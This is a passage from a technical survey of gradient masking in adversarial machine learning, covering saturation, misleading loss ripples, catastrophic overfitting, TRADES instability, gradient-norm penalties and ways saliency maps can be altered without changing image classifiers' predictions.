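A model masks its gradients at a given perturbation size if adversarial examples of that size exist but its gradients do not help to find them. If there are no such examples, a failed attack reflects real flatness. *Keep It Real* (2025) offers a comparison of the two cases, using defenses that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it to try to remove the perturbation. One of them, Hyperprior, did well against attacks that used its own gradients, but its accuracy collapsed under attacks that used substitute gradients or none. Another, which produces more realistic reconstructions, lost little accuracy under the same attacks, and attacks that used its own gradients were the most effective or nearly so. With pixel changes of 16/255, however, substitute gradients sometimes worked better on this second defense too, so a model may mask its gradients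 at one perturbation size and hardly at all at another.

A gradient can be small without masking anything, because PGD uses only the signs of its components. At (3, 2), the two-feature classifier's loss gradient is tiny, but the signs are still correct. At (10, 2), the score is 19, and single precision rounds the probability of class A to exactly 1. The computed loss gradient is then exactly zero, so PGD stops. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) documents this failure in trained networks that read marks on ballots. Two of the networks returned zero gradients because their confidence was too high for the arithmetic to represent accurately. Computing the loss from the logits in a different way made the attack work again.

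Masking gradients is therefore different from superficially satisfying a gradient penalty. A network can satisfy the penalty superficially without masking if its gradients are small but an attacker can still follow them to nearby errors. Some networks with masked gradients don't satisfy the penalty at all, because those gradients are very large.

A non-differentiable component is neither necessary nor sufficient for masking. The ReLU has no derivative at zero, but this hardly affects attacks. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) had language-model agents attack 51 implementations of published defenses, in stages that separate obtaining gradients from using them in an attack. The best agent got 31 of the defenses to run in a suitable form and obtained gradients for 22 of those. Where it failed to obtain gradients, the cause was almost always a non-differentiable component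 with no straightforward substitute. For 9 of the 22, a single gradient step still produced no working attack, because the gradients were nonzero but gave no useful direction. In one of these cases, the agent had caused the problem by inventing a gradient that returned the sum of the pixels.

An attack can also fail because it is set up badly. With a step size of 0.01 and ten steps, PGD lowers the two-feature classifier's score at (1, 2) only from 1 to 0.75, so the answer stays A even though the gradient is accurate. Fifty steps would move the input to (0.5, 2.5) and change the answer. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) lists weak attack settings and gradient masking as separate pitfalls. Programming errors can also make an attack fail. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, describes a defense whose accuracy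 under attack fell to zero after a change to one line of the evaluation code.

*Busting the Paper Ballot* draws this last boundary differently. It defines masking as an incorrect estimate of the gradient during an attack, which would include some faulty attack code. Whether the fault is in the code or the gradients are masked by the network itself, the failed attack is no evidence that the network has become less sensitive. The remedies differ, however. Correcting the code is enough to fix a coding error, while masking by the network calls for an attack that does not rely on the model's own gradients.

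### Masking as a matter of degree

Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, proposed measuring how strongly a network masks its gradients, not just whether it does, and tried several scores on 25 CIFAR-10 networks. One of the two that worked best is the cosine of the angle between the direction of a single gradient step from the image and the direction from the image to the point PGD reaches after ten steps. It is 1 if the two directions agree and near 0 if they are unrelated. The other measures how much PGD changes direction from one step to the next.

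The networks below show the range of the first score. All figures are for pixel changes of up to 8/255, with AutoAttack as a proxy for the strongest attack available.

| Training | Accuracy, one-step attack | Accuracy, AutoAttack | Cosine score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 43.0% | 0.0% | 0.06 |
| Adversarial, one step, 16/255 | 77.0% | 0.0% | 0.07 |
| Clipped weight updates | 54.0% | 0.0% | 0.12 |
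| Adversarial Interpolation | 76.0% | 39.0% | 0.45 |
| Penalty on the logit gradients | 18.5% | 10.0% | 0.67 |
| Adversarial, PGD, 8/255 | 35.0% | 27.5% | 0.72 |

The network trained on one-step attacks of 16/255 is the most extreme case. It classified 88.5 percent of images correctly under the attack it was trained on, more than the 71 percent it classified correctly without any attack. PGD reduced its accuracy to zero. Its loss rises sharply close to each image and then falls again, so the first step moves the attack in the wrong direction. Its loss gradient had an average length of 0.74, compared with 0.07 for an ordinary ResNet-18. This network's failure under PGD also qualifies the conclusion of Papernot and colleagues, because training against a finite perturbation does not prevent masking if the perturbation comes from a single gradient step.

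The network trained with the gradient penalty did not mask its gradients by this measure, since its score was close to that of the PGD-trained network. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was low but above the ordinary network's zero, so this was a small but real improvement in robustness. The penalty also lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 63.5 percent.

A low score means that the loss bends sharply near the image, but it suggests masking only when the network also appears robust to some attack. The ordinary ResNet-18, for example, has the lowest score in the table, although PGD easily finds its adversarial examples. Gomes adds that scores depend on the architecture and need to be compared with the score of a robust network of the same kind. The score also relies on PGD to find a good direction, so it should be less informative about a network on which PGD also fails.

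Whether a training method masks gradients can depend on chance. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) ran TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, ten times with the same settings, and seven of the runs showed signs of masking.

### A differentiable front end that defeated PGD

The networks in Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, do not fit any of the three types of obfuscated gradients. The researchers placed a small denoising network in front of an ordinary image classifier. The denoiser is fully differentiable and deterministic, and it has a skip connection, a path that carries the input directly to the output. Designers normally add skip connections to help gradients pass through a network. The researchers then used adversarial training to update only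 the denoiser, for at most one epoch and at a learning rate of around one millionth.

On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 with this front end classified 91 percent of unaltered images correctly, the same as without it. Under PGD with 50 steps and five restarts, accuracy was 88 percent, compared with zero for the classifier alone. The gradient-based attacks in AutoAttack reduced it only to 75 percent. But Square, which uses random search instead of gradients, reduced it to 1 percent. Accuracy fell to zero when Boytsov and colleagues used a form of BPDA that computes gradients as if the denoiser were absent but tests each result on the complete network. The same recipe gave similar results on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet and with vision transformers.

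They give two reasons besides the success of the bypass to attribute this to masking. First, attacks without gradients did better than attacks with them, whereas on adversarially trained networks with no front end, gradient-based attacks did better, as is usual. Second, accuracy under gradient-based attacks stayed above zero even when the attacker could change each pixel to any value, and so could replace the image with a picture of something else.

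Boytsov and colleagues looked for numerical faults but did not identify a precise mechanism. The front end barely changes its input, but it could still mask gradients, since Goodfellow's staircase masks them and also barely changes its input.

Choosing at random among three such networks for each prediction made the effect harder to detect. With classifiers that had undergone light adversarial training, this ensemble kept 90.8 percent accuracy under a version of AutoAttack extended with Square. Adversarial examples computed on the classifiers without their front ends reduced its accuracy to 18.2 percent. A standard set of attacks can therefore greatly overestimate robustness, even when it includes a gradient-free attack.

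### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

In 2024 Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a defense called Ensemble Everything Everywhere, which combines predictions from several layers of a network given noisy copies of the image at several resolutions. It had withstood strong standard attacks. Its gradients also looked meaningful, because when an attack pushed an image towards a chosen class, the changes looked to people like that class. Many researchers would take this as a sign that a network relies on the same features as people.

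In *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024), Zhang and colleagues traced much of the apparent robustness to the randomness and to the way the defense combines its predictions, both of which make the gradients unreliable. Attacks adapted to these features cut accuracy from 62 to 11 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 48 to 14 percent on CIFAR-100. These figures come from the corrected version of February 2025, which replaced the 4 and 1 percent first reported after a bug was found to have affected those results. They are still upper limits, since a better attack might lower them further. Gradients can evidently look sensible to people even when masking is severe.

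### How common masking is in recent work

Researchers still regard masking as a frequent problem. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2025 that masking and obfuscation are the most common reasons for incorrect claims of robustness. They count more than thirty published defenses that later analysis found ineffective, but do not say how many failed because of masking. The corrected version of *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* calls masking prevalent, and *Busting the Paper Ballot* calls it frequent. These are judgments by people who study broken defenses, and none comes with a rate comparable to the seven of nine in 2018.

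Checking for masking has become a normal part of proposing a defense. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), for example, includes a separate analysis of whether more attack steps do more damage and whether attacks with full access to the model outperform those without it. Sometimes such checks give evidence against masking. *Fluently Lying* (2026) reports unusual behavior under attack in an object detector designed for specialized hardware. Attacks that used the detector's own gradients had strong effects, while attacks transferred from other models had almost none, which is the opposite of what masking would produce.

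The checks work less well for newer kinds of systems. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness research, reports that no single procedure yet covers all of deterministic models, randomized models, models that combine images with text, and agents. One of its recent examples is diffusion purification, which removes perturbations from an image in many small denoising steps. Earlier evaluations computed the gradients through those steps incorrectly, so some of the robustness they reported came from errors in the attack.

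## How training for small gradients can hide sensitivity instead of removing it

A network can learn to mask its gradients even when nobody designed it to, because optimization favors any change that lowers the training objective. Researchers understand two such changes well. The network can become so confident at the training examples that the loss is flat there, or the loss surface can curve so sharply around an example that the gradient there points an attack in the wrong direction.

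### Saturation

Take a classifier with one input x that gives class 1 the probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵏˣ). The positive number k only scales the score, so the decision boundary is at x = 0 whatever its value. At a training point x = 1 with label 1, the size of the loss gradient is

k(1 − p) = k/(1 + eᵏ)

Raising k from 1 to 10 makes the first factor ten times larger but shrinks the second far more, so the gradient falls from 0.269 to 0.00045. The classifier makes the same decision at every input as before, and the smallest change to the input x = 1 that alters the decision is still 1. The table adds a second point with label 1, at x = −0.5, which the classifier gets wrong.

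| k | Loss gradient at x = 1 | Loss gradient at x = −0.5 | Logit gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.62 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.238 | 1.46 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.033 | 4.62 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 9.93 | 10 |

At x = 1, increasing k lowers both the penalty and the cross-entropy loss, which falls from 0.31 to 0.00005. (When k is below about 1.28, increasing it raises the penalty instead.) A penalty on the logit gradient would increase with this scaling, because the logit gradient is k itself.

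Mistakes limit how far scaling can go. At a misclassified point, 1 − p approaches 1 as k grows, so the gradient grows almost in proportion to k. If one training point in a hundred lies at x = −0.5 and the rest at x = 1, the average squared gradient rises from 0.08 at k = 1 to 0.99 at k = 10, because the increase at the misclassified point outweighs the decrease at the others. The gradient can also grow at correctly classified points close to the boundary. At x = 0.05, it rises from 0.49 to 3.8 for the same change in k. Saturation is therefore an easy way to satisfy the regularizer only for a network that classifies all its training examples correctly and by a good margin. Large networks often can, but they still make mistakes on held-out data, and the large gradients reappear there.

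Figures from Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues show both effects in an ordinary ResNet-50. The L1 norm of its loss gradient averaged 3,013 over 10,000 ImageNet validation images. Ten-step PGD failed on only 0.25 percent of the images, and on those the norm averaged 0.030. AutoAttack reduced the network's accuracy to zero, so the network was probably saturated on these images rather than robust. In an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the norm averaged 11.78 on the images that withstood PGD, which is small but far from zero.

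Label smoothing, a common training technique, discourages extreme confidence by setting the target for the correct class at a value such as 0.9 instead of 1. At x = 1, the size of the loss gradient becomes k times the difference between p and 0.9, which is about 1.0 for k = 10 and 0.17 for k = 1. At k = 2.2, p equals 0.9 and the loss gradient is zero, even though the logit gradient is 2.2. A loss gradient can thus vanish without saturation because the output matches its target.

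### Defensive distillation as a case of saturation

Defensive distillation caused saturation through its temperature, a number that divides the logits before the softmax. Ross and Doshi-Velez trained their distillation baseline at a temperature of 50 and removed the temperature for evaluation, which multiplies the logits by 50. If the one-input classifier behaves like k = 1 during training, it has k = 50 afterwards. Its loss gradient at x = 1 is then about 10⁻²⁰, and computing it in single precision gives exactly zero.

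The same thing happened in their networks on MNIST and on notMNIST, a set of letters in many typefaces. The fast gradient sign method usually left the distilled network's input images unchanged, but perturbations computed on another network fooled the distilled one.

A targeted attack also restored the gradients. This attack lowers the loss for a chosen wrong label, so every image counts as misclassified relative to that label. In the one-input example, the loss gradient for label 0 at x = 1 is kp, or about 50 when k is 50. The scaling that removed the gradient for the correct label enlarged this one. With k = 10, an attacker would not need a targeted attack, because the tiny gradient for the correct label still has the right sign.

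### Loss surfaces that misdirect a single step

Single-step adversarial training, which trains on images altered by the fast gradient sign method, can fail in a different way. The network can lower its loss on these images by becoming resistant to perturbations, but it can also do so by changing its gradient at the original image so that the method's single step produces a harmless perturbation.

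Let t be the position along one direction, with the image at t = 0 and perturbations allowed from −1 to 1, and let the loss be 1 + t. The single step goes to t = 1, where the loss is 2. Now add a small ripple:

L(t) = 1 + t − 0.1 sin(20t)

The ripple changes the loss by at most 0.1, but the slope at the image is now −1 instead of 1. The step therefore goes to t = −1, where the loss is about 0.09, so training finds almost nothing to correct even though the loss at t = 1 is still 1.91. PGD with steps of 0.25 also fails if it starts at the image, because it moves back and forth between 0 and −0.25. If it starts at 0.25, it reaches t = 1 in three steps.

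*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) gives the general form of this construction. A sine wave of height a and frequency m changes the loss by at most a but can change each component of the gradient by as much as ma, and m can be arbitrarily large. If the ripple above is half as high, the slope at the image is exactly zero and the loss at t = 1 is 1.95. A gradient-norm penalty would allow this version, which is another form of the staircase.

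*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) exposed the weakness of single-step training. Ross and Doshi-Velez summarize the result: an attacker could get around adversarial training by randomizing perturbations or transferring them from another model, though training on perturbations from several models helped.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step adversarial training often works for a while and then fails suddenly. Wong, Rice and Kolter named this catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free* (2020). *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) shows it in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with the fast gradient sign method and pixel changes of 8/255. At about epoch 13, accuracy under ten-step PGD dropped abruptly while accuracy under the single-step attack jumped. The jump appeared on test images as well as training images,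 so the network had overfitted to the attack rather than to its training set. The same paper found the effect with a different single-step attack, so it is not specific to the sign method.

Wong and colleagues made single-step training much more reliable by starting each step from a random point in the allowed set, but with step sizes above 11/255, accuracy under attack still ended at zero. To catch this failure, they ran five steps of PGD on one batch of training images after each epoch and stopped training when accuracy on that batch collapsed. With early stopping, even the larger step sizes gave some robustness.

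In the ripple example, a random start helps because the slope has the correct sign at about 63 percent of the positions between −1 and 1. But Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) that the method works because it makes the perturbations smaller, not because it makes them random. Starting at a random point and then clipping the result to the allowed set reduces the average perturbation to about the size of a plain step of 7/255. When they used a plain step of that size with no randomness, they got the same robustness. A smaller step gives the gradient less distance over which to change, but it also trains the network on weaker perturbations.

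To keep the full step size, they proposed a regularizer called GradAlign, which acts on the cause of the failure. It compares the loss gradient at the image with the gradient at a random point nearby:

1 − cos(∇ₓL(x), ∇ₓL(x + η))

where η is uniform random noise within the allowed range. The term is 0 when the two gradients point the same way and 2 when they point in opposite directions. For the straight loss 1 + t it is always 0, while for the rippled one it averages about 1.3. It depends only on the directions of the gradients, so a network cannot lower it by shrinking both through saturation. *SORA* (2026), a recent paper on fast adversarial training, describes GradAlign with a weight of 0.2 for all architectures and datasets, added to the loss on single-step examples with random starts.

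### TRADES and logit pairing

Attacks with more steps make this failure less likely but do not rule it out. TRADES adds a term, weighted by β, to the ordinary loss. This term uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much the network's output probabilities for an image differ from those for a perturbed copy. Li and colleagues chose the perturbed copy with a ten-step attack, yet some of their runs still ended with masked gradients.

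One such run on CIFAR-100 had 28.7 percent accuracy under ten-step PGD, while a normal run with the same settings had 24.4 percent. Under AutoAttack, the first network's accuracy was 10.4 percent and the second's was 20.3 percent, so choosing between them by PGD accuracy would have picked the worse network. Li and colleagues, following common practice, also used PGD accuracy to decide which epoch's weights to keep, which favors weights that mask gradients.

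The settings mattered a great deal. The table shows how many CIFAR-100 runs out of ten were at least eight percentage points more accurate under PGD than under Square, the random-search attack.

| Weight β | Batch size 128 | Batch size 256 | Batch size 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

On CIFAR-10, with β = 1 and a batch size of 256, only one run in six showed the gap. The result is therefore a reason for caution with some configurations, but it does not show that every network trained with TRADES has the gap.

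Li and colleagues attribute gradient masking to a loss term that compares two outputs of the same network instead of comparing the output for the perturbed image with the correct label. In one run, the weight gradients of this term spiked in the epoch when masking began, while those of the ordinary loss stayed fairly steady. In some epochs the network classified perturbed training images more accurately than unaltered ones, a sign that the attack was helping it. Some runs recovered without intervention after one large update, which led the researchers to add random noise to the images in ten batches whenever a test shows that PGD has stopped converging. In runs that would otherwise have masked their gradients, this raised average accuracy under AutoAttack from 12.9 to 20.0 percent, about the level of the normal runs.

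The TRADES term resembles logit pairing, a 2018 defense that trained a network to give similar logits to an image and its adversarial copy. Researchers abandoned logit pairing after several analyses, including *Logit pairing methods can fool gradient-based attacks*, found that the trained networks were less robust than they had seemed. Li and colleagues point out that none of those analyses had tested TRADES, which remained a standard baseline.

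### Does the gradient-norm penalty mask gradients?

Unlike single-step adversarial training, the gradient-norm penalty usually discourages the ripple, even though the two methods are nearly equivalent for very small perturbations. If the image can lie anywhere along the ripple, not just at t = 0, the slope has the wrong sign at a third of the positions, so even a randomly placed ripple helps the network against single-step attacks. But the average squared slope is three times that of the straight line, so the ripple increases the penalty unless its flat parts fall exactly on the training images. The network that Gomes trained with single steps of 16/255 fits this account. Its loss gradients were about ten times as long as an ordinary network's, which would have made a squared penalty about a hundred times as large.

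The first experiments with the penalty as a defense also suggest that it doesn't mask gradients. Ross and Doshi-Velez trained small convolutional networks on MNIST, notMNIST and photographs of house numbers. Their penalized networks resisted adversarial examples computed on other networks but seemed vulnerable to those computed from their own gradients, whereas masking would produce the opposite pattern. Examples computed on the penalized networks also fooled all the other networks, so the gradients carried useful information. The penalized networks hadn't saturated either. The probabilities they gave to wrong classes stayed above zero, while those of distilled networks vanished.

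These experiments provide less evidence about how robust the networks were. The accuracy tests used single-step attacks, which later work showed to be too weak. Ross and Doshi-Velez also ran iterative attacks, but they set no fixed limit on the perturbation, so the attacks often turned one digit into something that looked like another. They therefore asked 11 people to judge the images instead of reporting accuracy.

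### Finlay and Oberman's bounds and tests

Finlay and Oberman made the most direct case for the penalty. They start from a loss ℓ equal to the highest output for a wrong class minus the output for the correct class, so the classifier is right whenever ℓ is negative. Let ω(ε) be the largest amount by which ℓ can exceed its linear approximation for perturbations up to size ε. No perturbation of size less than ε can then cause an error if

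(−ℓ(x) − ω(ε)) / ‖∇ℓ(x)‖ ≥ ε

Suppose the correct class leads by 2, the gradient has length 0.5 and ε is 1. With ω = 0.3, the left side is 3.4, so the image is safe. With ω = 1.8, it is only 0.4, and the condition does not guarantee safety. The guarantee therefore requires a large lead and a small approximation error as well as a small gradient.

The penalty directly constrains only the gradient, but the approximation error also fell. In a CIFAR-10 network trained with a Euclidean penalty, the average gradient length fell from 3.05 to 0.35, and the estimate of ω(1) from 3.13 to 0.05. For an adversarially trained network, the corresponding values were 0.40 and 0.06. Finlay and Oberman estimated ω by sampling, using the same statistical approach as CLEVER, so Goodfellow's objection that random samples can miss narrow steep regions applies here too.

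Finlay and Oberman therefore also attacked the networks. For each of 1,000 images they ran PGD and three other attacks, including one that uses no gradients, and kept the smallest perturbation that any of them found. On most images, PGD found the smallest. On CIFAR-10 with pixel changes of 8/255, the penalty lowered the error rate under attack from 98.9 to 58.7 percent. Adversarial training with changes of the same size lowered it to 46.0 percent, nearly 13 points further, but took 12.1 hours instead of 5.2 and had an error rate of 16.3 percent on unaltered images, compared with 9.0. Finlay and Oberman describe adversarial training as better by about 5 percent, which matches a network they trained adversarially at 2/255, whose error rate under the 8/255 attack was 53.9 percent.

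The penalized network did best against Euclidean perturbations. The average distance to the nearest adversarial image was 0.81 for this network, compared with 0.74 for the better adversarially trained network and 0.12 for the ordinary one. But the adversarial training had limited the change to each pixel rather than the Euclidean length of the perturbation, and the penalized network had a higher error rate on unaltered images, 20.3 percent.

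Randomized smoothing provides a further test that does not depend on any attack. It classifies many noisy copies of an image and gives a guarantee for the majority answer, which masked gradients cannot inflate. At a Euclidean radius of 0.25, the guaranteed error rate was 47 percent for the penalized network and 90 percent for the ordinary one, which is no better than guessing. The guarantee covers only the smoothed version of the network, but the result is still strong evidence that the penalty had done more than hide adversarial examples from gradient attacks.

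Finlay and Oberman computed the penalty by moving each image a distance of 0.01 along the gradient and squaring the change in loss per unit of distance, instead of using double backpropagation. Their penalty therefore applies to the change in loss over a finite step, though a very short one compared with the distances to adversarial images.

### Images made by following the gradient

Srinivas and Fleuret trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100, then generated images by starting from random noise and repeatedly following a network's logit gradient to raise the score of a chosen class. A separately trained classifier recognized the chosen class in 80.07 percent of the images from a network trained with a gradient-norm penalty and 59.47 percent of those from the ordinary network. This process moves an input far from its starting point, so the penalty had apparently improved the gradients well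 away from the training examples.

This is weak evidence about masking, however. None of the images looked realistic, and the ordinary network's noisier ones still worked on the second classifier more than half the time. Adversarial patterns transfer between networks, so part of either score may come from patterns that classifiers share and people don't see. Ensemble Everything Everywhere also had sensible-looking gradients despite severe masking.

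### Weak results and the argument from input density

Other researchers got much less from the penalty. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts (2020), in *Second Order Optimization for Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability*, made the penalty as strong as they could while keeping accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images close to that of adversarial training. Under ten-step PGD with pixel changes of up to 8/255, the network trained with the penalty was 6.5 percent accurate, compared with 0.2 percent for ordinary training and 51.5 percent for adversarial training. The penalty helped more against perturbations of Euclidean length up to 0.5, raising accuracy from 6.9 to 32.3 percent, but adversarial training reached 68.8 percent.

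Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density*, argue that the penalty has a built-in limit. If we treat a classifier's logits as describing how probable an input is under each class, a small gradient for the correct class's logit smooths only that class's density. In the two-feature classifier, class A has the score 2x₁ − 0.5x₂ and class B always has zero, so for an example of class B the penalty on the correct logit is zero, however strongly the decision depends on x₁. Yang and colleagues instead penalize the gradient of the overall input density. This gradient is the average of all the classes' logit gradients, weighted by the class probabilities.

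The argument holds for penalties on the gradient of the correct class's logit but applies less well to the standard penalty of Ross and Doshi-Velez, because the loss gradient includes every class's logit. In the example, the loss gradient for label B is p times (2, −0.5), which is not zero.

Their experiments gave mixed results. On CIFAR-100 with pixel changes of 1/255, the older penalty raised accuracy under PGD only from 29.06 to 30.95 percent, while theirs raised it to 41.10 percent. The older penalty may have been too weak, since it hardly lowered accuracy on unaltered images, from 58.62 to 57.94 percent. On BlockMNIST, where each image combines a digit with a meaningless block, the older penalty raised accuracy under PGD from zero to 21.14 percent. Single-step adversarial training left accuracy at zero, and PGD training raised it to 28.05 percent. But the older penalty reduced the importance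 of the meaningless block, as measured with integrated gradients, by only about 5 percent.

These weak results count against the claim that the penalty rivals adversarial training, but they are not evidence of masking. When PGD reduces accuracy to 6.5 percent, the network's gradients are clearly useful to the attacker.

### Which tests can settle the question

Testing for masking requires a gradient-free attack, and three studies of the penalty included one. Finlay and Oberman chose their own, while Gomes used AutoAttack, which includes one, as did Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues. The table gives accuracy under the strongest attacks in each study.

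| Study | Images and pixel change | Attacks | Ordinary training | Gradient penalty | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finlay and Oberman | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD and three others | 1.1% | 41.3% | 54.0% |
| Tsiligkaridis and Roberts | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD | 0.2% | 6.5% | 51.5% |
| Gomes | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AutoAttack | 0.0% | 10.0% | 27.5% |
| Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues | ImageNet, 4/255 | AutoAttack | 0.0% | 51.6% | 56.1% |

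The ImageNet result is the strongest, and it is also evidence against saturation. The penalized network had small gradients on many more of the images it misclassified than the adversarially trained network did. If it had lowered its penalty by scaling up its scores, its gradients on those images would have been large. At smaller perturbations, training with the penalty nearly matched adversarial training, with 72.04 percent against 72.46 percent at 1/255.

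The large differences between studies probably come from how each applied the penalty. For limits on each pixel, the matching penalty uses the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components, as the two most successful studies did. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts cite Ross and Doshi-Velez for their version, which uses Euclidean length. Optimization also matters, since Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that training collapsed with a high initial learning rate or without an adaptive optimizer. Smooth activations helped the penalty much more than they helped adversarial training, where they raised accuracy under AutoAttack by only about one point. Finlay and Oberman nevertheless succeeded with ReLU networks. Their finite step may explain this, since a ReLU network's loss changes continuously with the input while its gradient jumps.

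More recent work bears on the dispute only indirectly. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) studies smooth activations further and tests with AutoAttack. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have retested these penalized networks with newer attacks. Doing so would be worthwhile because *Auto-ART* cites an attack that did more damage than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. A stronger attack could lower the 51.6 percent on ImageNet, but only a drop to near zero would show that the penalty had just hidden the network's sensitivity.

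## Why a network's predictions do not fix its saliency map

A network's predictions depend on its output values, while its gradient saliency map depends on the slopes of those outputs with respect to the input. Two networks can agree on all the data, or even on every possible input, and still have completely different maps. A saliency penalty can therefore correct the map without correcting the predictions.

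### Adding the same function to every class score

The softmax depends only on the differences between class scores. Srinivas and Fleuret use this fact to change a classifier's logit gradients at will. Take any function g of the input and add it to every class score, so that fᵢ(x) becomes fᵢ(x) + g(x). The probability of class i is then

exp(fᵢ + g) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ + g) = exp(g) exp(fᵢ) / (exp(g) Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)) = pᵢ

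The factor exp(g) cancels at every input, so the probabilities don't change. But each logit gradient becomes ∇fᵢ + ∇g, and ∇g can be anything.

The loss gradient stays the same. It is a sum of the logit gradients with weights pₖ − yₖ, and these weights add up to zero, so ∇g drops out. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) derives the same result for the gradient of a class probability.

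In the two-feature classifier, class A has the score 2x₁ − 0.5x₂ and class B has the score 0. Suppose someone has marked x₂ as irrelevant. Adding g = 0.5x₂ to both scores gives 2x₁ for A and 0.5x₂ for B. The gradient of A's logit is now (2, 0), so a saliency penalty on that logit is zero, although the classifier depends on x₂ exactly as before. For examples of class B, however, the penalty on the correct logit has risen from 0 to 0.25. A more flexible g can have slope 0.5 along x₂ at the training examples of class A and slope 0 at those of class B, which makes the penalty zero at every training example.

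Penalizing the gradients of all the logits reduces this freedom but does not remove it. The slopes along x₂ are −0.5 for A and 0 for B, and their squares add up to 0.25. Adding g = 0.25x₂ to both logits changes the slopes to −0.25 and 0.25, which halves the sum. No other g can lower the sum further, because adding the same function to both logits keeps their slopes 0.5 apart.

Real networks can represent many such shifts. The last layer usually computes each class score as a weighted sum of features, so adding the same weights to every class adds the same function to every score. In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023), Lerma and Lucas built a shift into VGG19, an image classifier already trained on ImageNet. They summed the activations in the top left position of its last pooling layer, multiplied the total by ten and added the result to every class score.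 They made heat maps with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients with respect to a late layer instead of the pixels. In their examples, the shift moved the maps computed from logits to the top left corner of the image but did not change the maps computed from probabilities.

Further training with the cross-entropy loss would not undo this change, because the loss does not depend on the added term. For the same reason, the loss does not counteract a shift that lowers a penalty on logit gradients. Apart from any weight decay, only the penalty affects g, so training can lower the penalty this way without reducing accuracy.

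The shift does not affect a regularizer that uses the loss gradient, or the original saliency penalty of Ross and colleagues, which uses log probabilities. However, such gradients saturate. Lerma and Lucas generally recommend probabilities for saliency maps, except for methods that suffer from vanishing gradients. The gradient of the difference between two class scores is unaffected by the shift and does not saturate. In the example, it is (2, −0.5) for any g, however confident the classifier is.

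The shift requires at least two scores that can move together, so it is impossible in a network with a single output, such as one that predicts a number.

### A ripple too small to affect predictions

Loss gradients can also change if the network's values change slightly. For example, the sine ripple that misdirects single-step attacks, e sin(mx) with e = 0.001 and m = 10,000, changes values by at most 0.001 but slopes by up to 10.

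Adding this ripple to the two-feature classifier's logit along x₁ can change the slope from 2 to anything between −8 and 12. At (1, 2), the ripple changes the probability of class A by at most 0.0002. The classifier's answer can change only where the original logit is within 0.001 of zero.

For digital images the values need not change at all. An 8-bit image has pixel values at multiples of 1/255. If m is about 9,613, the sine completes exactly six periods between neighboring pixel values, so it is zero at every value a pixel can take, and its slope there is always m. Subtracting

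2 sin(mx₁)/m − 0.5 sin(mx₂)/m

from the logit therefore makes the logit gradient zero at every 8-bit input and leaves every prediction on such inputs the same. Between those inputs the logit changes by less than 0.0003. This is the sine staircase with much narrower steps.

The ripple is easy to remove by measuring the slope over a longer distance. Its period is about 0.0006, so the change in output over a step of 0.1 gives the original slope to within 0.02. Averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the input, as the explanation method SmoothGrad does, also works. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.001, this multiplies the ripple's slope by e⁻⁵⁰. Neither method removes a smooth softmax shift from the logits.

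Such a fast ripple is also hard for a network to produce, because it needs a curvature of 100,000. But when a prediction is confident, a much slower ripple can be enough to change the loss gradient's direction. At (3, 2), the two-feature classifier's loss gradient is only about (−0.013, 0.003). A ripple of height 0.001 with m = 20 has slopes of up to 0.02, so it can reverse the sign of the larger component. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that noise from training could dominate the loss gradient in the same way on examples that a network classifies confidently.

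### Slopes that the data leave undetermined

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, use a different kind of freedom. They assume that the data lie on a d-dimensional manifold S inside a D-dimensional input space, where d is much smaller than D. Training, validation and test examples all come from S, so accuracy measures only how the network behaves on S. The network's slopes in the other D − d directions do not affect accuracy.

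Let f be any smooth function on S, and suppose we choose slopes at each point of S for the directions perpendicular to S, varying smoothly from point to point. By their extension theorem, there is a smooth function F on the whole input space that equals f on S and has the chosen perpendicular slopes there. Because F equals f on S, its slopes along S are those of f.

The proof first builds F near one point. Choose local coordinates in which S is the set where the last D − d coordinates are zero, and let

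F(x₁, …, x_D) = f(x₁, …, x_d) + Σ vᵢ(x₁, …, x_d) xᵢ

where the sum runs over the last D − d coordinates and vᵢ is the slope chosen for each. On S these coordinates are zero, so F equals f, and the derivative of F with respect to xᵢ is vᵢ. To cover the whole space, the proof combines the local functions in a weighted average, with smooth weights that add up to one everywhere. The weights vary from place to place, which could disturb the slopes. But on S all the local functions have the same value, and the derivatives of the weights add up to zero, so the chosen slopes survive.

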